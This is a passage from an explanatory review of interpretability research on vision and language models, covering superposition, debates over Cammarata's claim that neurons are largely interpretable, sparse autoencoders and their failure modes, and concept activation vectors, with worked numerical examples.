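The usual explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) uses it to explain why some neurons match a clear feature, such as a dog's snout, and others do not. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues think there is ample evidence for superposition.

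Suppose a layer has two units and needs to represent cat faces, car fronts and lamps. Three perpendicular directions don't fit into two dimensions, but three directions 120 degrees apart do. (To keep the example short, the two units may take negative values.)

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat face | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Car front | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Lamp | −1 | 0 |

Unit 1 now responds equally to cats and cars. A later layer can measure how much "cat" there is by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching number in the cat row and adding the products. For an image of a cat, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1. The same calculation gives −0.5 with both the car row and the lamp row, although the image contains neither. These unwanted readings are called interference. Setting negative values to zero removes them here, so the readings are correct as long as the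 image contains only one of the three things.

| In the image | Units 1 and 2 | Readings for cat, car, lamp | With negatives set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.5, 0.87 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat and car | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When an image contains a cat and a car, both readings drop to half. When all three things are present, the layer's output is the same as for an empty image. Superposition is therefore useful only if the features seldom occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of images, about 1% of the images that contain any of them contain more than one, compared with 57% if each appears in half of all images. Larger layers have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions, with less interference between any two.

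Under this hypothesis, naming units is nearly hopeless. The layer in the example could just as well have paired cats with lamps, so researchers can't learn anything about cats or cars from their pairing. They would first have to find the feature directions, which sparse autoencoders are designed to do.

A polysemantic unit isn't proof of superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways it can arise. In one, the features have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the units. This is why unit C in the rotation example responds to both lamps and beds, although the layer has enough room for both. Some methods keep the unit but separate the concepts it responds to. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) does this by identifying the circuit, or group of connected units, behind each concept.

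### The cat-and-car unit again

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped make the case for superposition, turned against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI startup Goodfire. The essay argues that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the famous examples.

Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay, describes the new interpretation of the cat-and-car unit as a detector of V shapes. The pointed face of a fox, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all activate it. Round faces, balls and wheels push its activation below zero. Older synthetic images suggested an animal because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that the search for the highest activation added whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team constrained the search to follow how real images activate the unit, and looked at what lowers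 its activation as well as what raises it.

The flames and the spray are good evidence because they are neither cats nor cars, so the old reading gives no reason to expect a response to them. The round shapes are weaker evidence. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) points out that the network discards negative values, so it's unclear what effect an image that produces one has in the network. A round shape might still matter by cancelling part of the response to a V in the same place. The paper also found that the images that most activate a unit in the later layers often look unrelated to those that most inhibit it, so a pair of opposites like V and round may be unusual.

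*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing an explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain the result is. The most useful test images for this unit would be of cat faces and cars that contain no V. If the new reading is right, these images should hardly activate it.

Another famous case, from 2020, is a car detector that appeared to send its signal into a group of dog units. Cammarata and Chris Olah took this for superposition, in which the network stores "car" across the dog units for a later layer to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later unit uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog units respond to symmetrical things that face the camera, and they help the network recognize both cars and dogs.

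Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a unit comes to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those, as training continues. One language-model neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone describes a vision unit that first responded to canola flowers, then to other yellow things, round things and dogs in canola fields, and eventually to broccoli.

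It's easy to invent a chain like this after the fact, because a few steps can connect almost any two things. The idea has more support than that, because Cammarata watched units grow during training. A good test would be to predict a unit's next offshoot before it appears.

### Retraining InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is older than several techniques that make deep networks easier to train, and researchers had found almost no interpretable units in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. In this account, the original units were hard to interpret because the deep layers had learned poorly, and weak visualisation tools made the problem look worse.

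If a shortage of units caused superposition, smaller networks should have more of it. Cammarata trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. The smaller networks have coarser units, such as one unit for many kinds of car, while the larger ones have separate units for several kinds. Leiphone describes a more extreme test. Cammarata cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten units were interpretable, and one, for curves and rings, replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

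That is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks pack unrelated things together whenever they run out of room. The figure of 99–100% is harder to assess, because it depends on what counts as easy to interpret. When Zimmermann and colleagues measured whether people could predict a unit's response, none of the newer networks did better than InceptionV1, including ResNet-50, which already had some well-known improvements for training deep layers. The results could both be true, since a large change in the last layer might not show up in an average over the whole network, and a unit can have an obvious theme without being predictable on ordinary images.

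Units in the last layer should also be the easiest to name, since that layer sits just below ImageNet's categories. Repeating the 2017 rotation there would be a useful control. If people also found most of the rotated units easy to interpret, the high figure would reflect the pictures or the raters more than the units.

### Neurons in language models

Much of the new evidence concerns language models, which are mostly transformers. In Goodfire's papers, a neuron is a hidden unit of the small network that processes each vector between the attention steps. Unlike the units of InceptionV1, these neurons can output strong negative values as well as positive ones, so each has two "poles" to explain.

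In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata warns that the new numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats.

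The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), has firmer measurements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a piece of text) to only a few of its many small networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those networks raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single kind of computational role or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

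Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is lenient because an overly broad description can pass it, as "animal" could for the pet unit. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

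Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If the same is true of image networks, a name that fits only a unit's strongest activations may account for more of the unit's influence than the poor results on moderate activations suggest.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely in two unrelated settings: texts about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and texts about the Gospel of John. It looks polysemantic if judged only by the unrelated topics that activate it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

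These results need not conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that single neurons are hard to interpret. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the MLP hidden units. This is partly because compression is more necessary in the residual stream, and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Kim and colleagues worked on the residual stream, so their "neurons" are apparently entries of that vector, while Goodfire's are the hidden units. Whether single units in a vision transformer can be named may therefore depend on whether "units" means residual stream entries or MLP hidden units.

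### What the critics dispute

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reactions to the essay collected by MIT Technology Review. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture.

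Potts has a point about the essay, which was presented as an informal working hypothesis, but he made it before the companion paper and its measurements appeared. Hilton's number and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. One can know what nearly every neuron does without knowing how they produce an answer together. Cammarata has acknowledged that some readers took the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

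The number of neurons involved supports Hilton's side. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can follow 286,000 neurons, even with a perfect description of each. The study did not test the descriptions.

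testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results came from, and would like to see the methods tried on nonsense, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to get round its safeguards. The equivalent for a radiologist would be the unusual scan, which is also where an explanation would be most welcome.

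### Clear units without a domain term

Even if Cammarata is right about vision networks, a unit can be clear without matching an expert's terms. "V shape" is a good name for the cat-and-car unit, but it isn't useful to a vet or a mechanic. The same goes for "symmetrical and facing the camera". Kim and colleagues found many features of this sort in the middle layers of vision transformers, including one for the narrow space between two objects and others for vanishing points. People could identify them, but only with considerable effort.

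Coarse units in small networks can be clear but too broad for an ecologist, such as a unit that responds to trees of every species. Recursive generalization doesn't help the ecologist either. A researcher with a record of the training can see how a canola unit came to include broccoli, and may consider the unit explained, but someone using it to map canola fields will still get false positives from broccoli.

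Much of the disagreement about units comes from confusing whether each unit has a describable function with whether each concept has its own unit. Cammarata's evidence is almost all about units having functions. Fong and Vedaldi showed that most concepts don't have their own unit, and the people for whom CLIP has no unit are further examples. Each unit can have a describable function even if most concepts don't have their own unit. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

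An expert starts from a concept such as pleural effusion, which on an upright chest X-ray often appears as a white area at the base of the lung with an upper edge that curves upwards at the side. A network might detect it with one unit for curved edges, another for white areas low in the image and a third for a missing outline of the diaphragm. A researcher could describe each unit correctly and still find none that should be named "pleural effusion", because that name would apply to a combination of the three.

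## Replacing units with features learned by a sparse autoencoder

A concept such as "pleural effusion" may correspond to a combination of units. Fong and Vedaldi needed labels to find such combinations, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to find useful ones without labels. Researchers hope that these combinations match human concepts better than single units do, especially if superposition has spread many features over a smaller number of units.

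### Encoding and rebuilding an activation vector

An SAE is a small network that learns from the activations of another network, which stays as it is. Its input is an activation vector *v*, the outputs of all the units in a layer at one position. An encoder turns *v* into a code *z*, a list of numbers that are mostly zero, and a decoder then rebuilds *v* from the code as well as it can. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, give the basic version as

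$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\right), \qquad \hat v = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}z + b$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and *b* is a vector that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. Each number in *z* is the activation of one *latent*. Every latent also has its own direction in the layer, stored in *W*<sub>dec</sub>, and these directions make up the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts the weights and *b* to minimise

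$$L = \lVert v-\hat v\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one, which stops the code from leaving out too much. The second term penalizes every active latent by adding up the activations of all the latents, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

The two-unit layer in the earlier example stores cat faces as (0.5, 0.87), car fronts as (0.5, −0.87) and lamps as (−1, 0). Suppose an SAE with three latents has learned exactly these directions for both its encoder and its decoder, and *b* is zero.

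| In the image | Activation vector | Code (cat, car, lamp) | Rebuilt vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.5, 0.87 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.87 |
| Cat and car | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |

The SAE rebuilds the cat's vector perfectly from the code (1, 0, 0). The code (2, 1, 1) would give the same vector, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, so the reconstruction term is the same for both. The sparsity term adds up to 1 for the first code and 4 for the second, so training favours the first. When the image contains a cat and a car, this encoder gives the cat and car latents half the right value. The code (1, 1, 0) would rebuild the vector exactly, but one pass through the encoder doesn't find it.

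Real SAEs are much larger and have to learn their directions, starting from random weights. Pach and colleagues applied SAEs to layers of CLIP with 1,024 units, and their largest SAE had 65,536 latents, 64 times the number of units. Many newer designs limit the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the *K* largest activations for each input, while a BatchTopK SAE keeps *K* per input on average, so complicated images can use more. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries. The smallest group of latents has to rebuild the vector alone, as does each larger group that contains it, which pushes the first latents towards general features.

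### Do latents have clearer meanings than units?

Pach and colleagues introduced a monosemanticity score to measure how alike the images are that activate a unit or latent. They mostly worked with CLIP's class token, an extra vector that collects information about the whole image, so their latents have no positions. For latent *k*, the score is

$$MS_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

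where *s<sub>nm</sub>* is the similarity of images *n* and *m* according to another network, DINOv2, and *ã<sub>n</sub>* is the latent's activation for image *n*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A latent that fires only for koalas scores high, and one that fires for mobile phones and rulers scores low.

In CLIP's last layer, the units all scored about 0.01. The latents of a Matryoshka SAE with as many latents as the layer has units averaged 0.16. The best latent reached 0.82, and about 90% scored higher than the units. Since this SAE added no dimensions, Pach and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to sparsity.

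They also checked the score against human judgement. In 1,000 questions, people on Mechanical Turk saw two sets of images and chose the one that looked more focused on a single thing. The majority choice matched the score in 82.8% of questions. Agreement was 56.6% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The score is a reasonable measure of how alike a set of images looks to people, but it doesn't measure whether they would have a word for what the images share.

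The comparison with units is weaker evidence than it appears. Rescaling sets a unit's lowest activation to 0 and its highest to 1. Since these units output negative as well as positive numbers, a photograph that hardly affects a unit ends up somewhere in the middle and still gets a substantial weight. With 50,000 test photographs, the few that activate the unit strongly have very little effect on its score. The results fit this explanation, because the units' scores are almost identical, at 0.0135 ± 0.0003, and close to the average similarity of any two photographs, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports as about 0.01 for DINOv2. The score is therefore very weak evidence of whether a unit's top images have something in common. Latents avoid this problem because they output zero for most photographs.

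Kim and colleagues' blind comparison and Ahmed and colleagues' robot study are better evidence that latents beat units. But Pach and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, compared latents with residual stream entries in most of the layers they studied, so MLP hidden units might still do better.

Clearer latents also have a drawback. Pach and colleagues varied *K* in a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's last layer and measured how much of the variation in the activation vectors the SAE could reconstruct.

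| *K* | Variation rebuilt | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

At *K* = 20, their usual setting, the latents miss a third of the variation, so an explanation based on them may well leave out something the network uses.

The middle layers scored much lower than the later ones. With four times as many latents as units, a BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.04 at layer 11 of CLIP, 0.08 at layer 17 and 0.20 at layer 22. The score may explain part of this gap, because it is based on the similarity of whole photographs and so undervalues the textures and simple shapes that are common in middle layers. A latent for vertical stripes, for example, would fire for both zebras and picket fences. A person would spot the stripes at once, but DINOv2 probably treats the images as very different.

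### A loose fit to the tree of life

If latents match human concepts, their arrangement should resemble human classifications. Pach and colleagues tested this with a Matryoshka SAE trained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs sorted by species. They gave it five groups of latents, sized to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. For each latent, they took the 16 images that activated it most and scored each pair by the most specific taxonomic rank the two images shared, with kingdom counting as 1, phylum as 2 and family as 5.

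A perfect match would give averages from 1 for the most general group to 5 for the most specific. The actual averages were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. The later groups are somewhat more specific, but the three latents in the first group, which should correspond to kingdoms, fire most strongly for species that typically share a class. Looking only at the top images may exaggerate how specific the latents are, since the 16 strongest images for a latent that responds to all birds could all show owls. Even so, the averages only weakly support Pach and colleagues' tentative claim that the two hierarchies are aligned.

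*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted SAEs to every layer of DINOv2 and found that ImageNet's hierarchy of categories appears in the later layers.

### Rediscovering objects and fish parts

A more direct test is to train an SAE without labels and check whether any of its latents match concepts that people have already labelled. Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) ran this test on DINOv3 in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the patch vectors DINOv3 produces for ImageNet photographs, then tested them on ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined 150 kinds of object.

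For each kind of object, they picked the latent that best predicted which patches showed it, as measured by average precision. This score is 1 if every patch showing the object activates the latent more than every other patch does. They compared the SAEs with two older label-free methods: k-means clustering, which sorted the patches into 16,384 groups, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most.

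| Method | Mean average precision | Objects scoring at least 0.3 | Top 16 patches that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 79.5% |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% | 61.2% |
| Basic SAE | 0.313 | 41.7% | 74.8% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.319 | 45.0% | 80.8% |

The SAEs do far better in the first two columns. In the last column, k-means does almost as well as the best SAE, although it found hardly any of the objects, which again shows how little can be learned from top images. PCA was at a disadvantage because it had at most 1,024 directions to choose from, but k-means had as many candidates as the SAEs.

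Stevens and colleagues then trained a Matryoshka SAE on 56,300 photographs of fish and tested it on ten body parts, such as the eye and the dorsal fin. Mean average precision was 0.61, and nine of the ten parts had a latent that scored at least 0.3. This is the best evidence so far that latents can match a specialist's terms. Parts that covered few patches scored lower, which is discouraging for finding small or rare things, including most lesions.

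The comparison shows that SAEs beat other ways of finding features without labels, but it did not test them against DINOv3's own units. For more than half of the ADE20K objects, no latent reached even 0.3. Stevens and colleagues tested layers from the second half of each network, and the match improved towards the end of the network.

### Splitting, absorption and merging

Some mismatches follow from the way SAEs learn. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird with a striped belly. An SAE may have one latent for stripes and another for bellies but none for striped bellies, a mismatch called *splitting*. Both latents are easy to understand, and the SAE can reuse them, because stripes also occur on wings and most bellies are plain. But an ornithologist looking for "striped belly" finds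 only two latents that each fire for many other birds. Requiring both to fire narrows the results but still includes birds with striped wings and plain bellies.

In *absorption*, a general latent fails to activate on some of the images it should activate on, because a more specific latent already represents the general concept there. Grandien and colleagues use the example of tennis. A photograph of a tennis racket should activate both a latent for tennis and one for rackets, but the sparsity term discourages using both. Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and the photograph contains one unit of each. Two separate latents would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. In a TopK SAE, using a single latent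 also frees one of the *K* places. Training therefore favors adding the tennis direction to the racket latent and switching the tennis latent off when a racket is present. Counting tennis photographs with the tennis latent would then miss the ones with rackets.

Grandien and colleagues compared six types of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encoder of Gemma 4, and found a softer form of absorption, in which both latents fire but the general one gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger. Some of this is reasonable, since a network can detect an egg with more confidence than it can identify the egg as a chicken's. Matryoshka SAEs reduced complete absorption but not the soft form. H-SAE has a built-in hierarchy, so its general latents fire reliably alongside the specific ones, but its supposedly specific latents were often more abstract than the general ones or had no clear meaning.

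*Merging*, the opposite of splitting, occurs when one latent represents several things that often appear together. When Klotz and colleagues looked for the latent that best matched "sports ball", its four top images all related to tennis, and one showed no ball. Their latents for orange upperparts fired mostly for birds with orange underparts, so they had captured the colour but not its location on the bird.

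The original network can also cause a latent to merge distinct concepts. In an SAE trained on CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found one general latent that covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, probably because CLIP learned from captions, in which "pool" can mean a place to swim or a game. The latent corresponds to an English word rather than a visual category.

### Why a lawn ends up in pieces

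An SAE that works on patches can also split a region among several latents. For example, a grass latent may fire on only part of a lawn while other latents cover the rest, which leaves holes in the grass latent's feature map. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) traces this *fragmentation* to the SAE's training loss.

If two latents, A and B, reconstruct grass equally well, an SAE could represent a row of four lawn patches using A for all four or alternating between A and B. The loss is the same either way, because it adds up the reconstruction error and sparsity penalty of each patch separately. Mencattini and colleagues prove that shuffling all the patches also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't favour using one latent for the whole lawn, and if B reconstructs shaded grass slightly better, using B for the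 shaded patches gives a lower loss even when this splits the lawn into scattered pieces.

Attention has already mixed information from the surroundings into each patch's vector, but the SAE still selects latents for each patch independently. It therefore ignores useful information from neighbouring patches. In DINOv2, a patch's real neighbours predict its activations better than the same number of random patches from the same image do.

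Mencattini and colleagues' *Spatial-SAE* writes each patch's code as the sum of a smooth part *s*, for things that extend over several patches, and a local part *r*, for edges and small objects. It adds a new term to the loss:

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\left[\kappa\sum_i\lVert r_i\rVert^2+\sum_{\text{neighbours }i,j} w_{ij}\left(\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert^2-\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert^2\right)\right]$$

Here *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight given to a pair of neighbouring patches, and *μ* sets the strength of the term. The loss now rises when the smooth parts of neighbours differ and falls when their local parts differ. The *κ* part keeps that second effect from growing without limit. If A covers the whole lawn with an activation of 1, the smooth parts never differ and add nothing to the loss. If A and B alternate, each pair of neighbours contributes 1² + 1² = 2. With three pairs, each with a weight of 1, the loss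 is 3*μ* higher for the alternating version.

The encoder also changes. It estimates a patch's smooth part from the neighbouring patches alone, then uses the local part to explain what remains.

In artificial data with known concepts, the spatial version recovered them better in 96% of matched comparisons, averaged over four types of SAE. Mencattini and colleagues designed these data to contain both smooth and local patterns, so this result is not very surprising. Their test on DINOv2 and ADE20K is more informative. For each kind of object, they compared the best latent with a classifier trained on the labels. In TopK SAEs, the latent's F1 rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of the classifier's. A score for how much more alike the codes are within an object than across its boundary rose from 15.5 to 25.9. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also rated the new feature maps as clearer and more consistent,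 but no people rated them.

The reconstruction is worse than a standard SAE's, mostly in fine detail. The standard SAE reconstructed a larger share of the variation, by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that change quickly. Mencattini and colleagues consider this acceptable because they think concepts are not found in the fine detail. That is plausible for lawns and ceilings, but a radiologist may be looking for a small nodule or a hairline fracture. The local part of the code might still capture these, but a test on scenes full of large objects can't show whether it does.

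### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent can match a concept on thousands of photographs and still respond to something else that usually appears with that concept. Klotz and colleagues designed their study to detect this. They trained four types of SAE on whole-image vectors from the last layers of CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. They took their concepts from the existing labels of two datasets. CUB labels 312 attributes of birds, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO labels 80 kinds of object in photographs of everyday scenes.

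Because of splitting, they matched each attribute to a group of up to three latents. The procedure picks the latent that best fits the attribute, sets aside the images it accounts for, and picks the next latent for the remaining images. It stops when another latent would not improve the match. The group counts as active if any of its latents fires, and its score is the F1 between its firings and the labels.

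Groups of latents beat single latents for every type of SAE on both collections. They still performed well below a classifier trained on the labels, so the vectors contain information about the attributes that a small group of latents doesn't capture. The procedure also can't handle an example given by Klotz and colleagues. A group that fires for stripes or bellies is worse at finding striped bellies than the stripe latent alone, because identifying a striped belly requires the stripe and belly latents to fire together. The method helps when an SAE has divided an attribute into narrower versions, such as striped bellies on small birds and on large ones.

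A larger dictionary offers more candidates, so some will match by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on an untrained SAE with random weights and subtracted its score. They also used the untrained SAE to check other measures. The average monosemanticity score was nearly the same for trained SAEs, the untrained one and random activations. This is another reason for caution about that score, although Pach and colleagues designed it for individual latents. The untrained SAE even scored higher than the trained ones on a measure of how well the codes preserve the similarities between images.

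This control randomises the SAE but leaves the network unchanged. Training an SAE on a network with random weights would instead test whether the latents reflect anything the network has learned. Given the cases in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a good match between latents and human concepts needs to be checked against that control too.

Klotz and colleagues then used an image generator to create pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. In the bird pairs, a plain breast might become spotted. In the scene pairs, one kind of object, such as an umbrella, disappears. After automatic checks and human review, they kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the group for the added attribute switched on and the group for the removed one switched off. The untrained SAE and random activations scored almost zero on this test.

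With larger dictionaries, the two tests often gave conflicting results. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's vectors for birds, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes, three of the four SAE types responded less reliably to edits with the largest dictionaries, even though their match with the labels had not worsened.

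A likely reason is that attributes are correlated. A latent for one species predicts that species' breast pattern very well, and a large dictionary has room for many such latents. But changing the breast pattern doesn't change the species, so the latent stays active.

The pattern has exceptions. With CLIP's bird vectors, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs did well or badly on both tests at about the same sizes. With DINOv2, the decline was milder, and Matryoshka SAEs responded best to the bird edits in the largest dictionaries. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, which is sensible for these collections but hard to apply to the dictionaries of 16,384 or 65,536 latents that others train on far more varied images. In the bird collection, two of the SAE types rebuilt new images worse as they grew, so they may have had too few photographs to learn from.

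Klotz and colleagues also checked what happened to attributes they had not edited. The matched groups switched on or off in 12% of these cases for scenes and 21% for birds, which the researchers describe as low. Some of these changes may come from faulty edits, since a blind recheck rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic check. But false changes in about one in five cases for birds are still worrying for anyone who wants to use such a group to detect a single attribute.

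### Concepts missing from the dictionary

An expert may look for a concept and find no latent for it. Klotz and colleagues saw this with purple underparts, which very few of the birds have. None of the four top images for the matched latents showed purple underparts.

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured how common such gaps are. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 22 of CLIP, using ImageNet photographs. They then used CLIP-Dissect to give each latent the best-fitting name from a list, and counted a concept as present if at least one latent received its name.

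| List | Concepts | Present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broden | 1,197 | 96.3% |
| ImageNet concepts, shorter list | 4,729 | 72.8% |
| ImageNet concepts, longer list | 7,827 | 55.3% |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 61.9% |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 28.0% |

The two ImageNet lists matter most, because the SAE was trained on ImageNet and still lacked 27% to 45% of the concepts. But these figures depend heavily on the naming method. Each latent gets only one name, so if a list contains both "sofa" and "couch", one of them may count as missing even though the SAE has a good latent for sofas. Many common English words also describe things a photograph can't show. The high figure for Broden is no more reliable, because with 55 latents for every concept, a name can easily go to a latent that fits it badly.

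Kulkarni and colleagues also measured whether switching on a latent makes the multimodal model LLaVA mention the concept the latent is named after. A latent named "file cabinet", for instance, made LLaVA answer "fax". Only 18.8% of latents scored above average both on this test and on how well their names fitted.

For their repair, they borrowed from concept bottleneck models, which make a network predict through a fixed list of named concepts. They deleted the latents that did worst on the two tests, kept 30,000, and added a new latent for each concept on the user's list that the remaining latents lacked. Nobody had to label any images, because CLIP estimated how strongly each concept was present in each photograph, and the new latents learned to reproduce those estimates. The new latents also learned to make up for the reconstruction quality lost with the deleted ones.

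| Latents | How well names fit | Effect on LLaVA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original SAE, all | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Repaired SAE, all | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Across three systems, Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in the ability to steer the output. In the system shown here, deleting bad latents accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The kept latents alone average 0.238 for name fit, and adding the new ones raises this only to 0.244. The new latents have the best-fitting names, but the test is somewhat biased in their favour because their training and scoring both used CLIP, though in different versions.

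The new latents are still valuable because they add the user's own concepts to the dictionary, but their quality is limited by how well CLIP represents those concepts. CLIP's training data probably includes plenty of captions that mention a butterfly net and far fewer that correctly describe a pleural effusion. The expert would have to supply the examples for terms like "pleural effusion".

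## Starting from the expert's terms and looking for them in the layer

If an expert can supply examples of a term, a researcher can use them to search a trained network for the direction that best fits the term, or to train a new network that must use the term as an intermediate step in its predictions. Neither approach requires a single unit or latent that already matches the term.

### Concept activation vectors

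*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known way to search a layer for a human concept. To look for stripes, a researcher collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. The researcher runs both sets through the network, records the activations of one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The *concept activation vector* (CAV) is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary in activation space and points towards the striped side. In one experiment, 30 photographs per concept were enough.

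A CAV shows how the layer represents stripes, but the network might make no use of them. To test this, Kim and colleagues calculate how much the score for a category such as "zebra" would change if the activations moved slightly along the CAV:

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the layer's activation vector for image *x*, *h<sub>k</sub>* is the rest of the network up to the score for category *k*, ∇ is the gradient, and *v* is the CAV, scaled to length 1. The TCAV ("testing with CAVs") score is the share of the category's images for which *S* is positive. A score near 1 means moving towards stripes nearly always raises the zebra score, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

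Suppose a layer has two units and the CAV for stripes is (0.8, 0.6). For the first photograph in the table, *S* is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.46. The last column uses a second CAV, which the classifier might have produced from a different set of random photographs.

| Zebra photograph | Gradient | *S* with CAV (0.8, 0.6) | *S* with CAV (0.6, 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
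| 2 | 0.2, −0.2 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.3, 0.1 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| TCAV score | | 0.75 | 0.50 |

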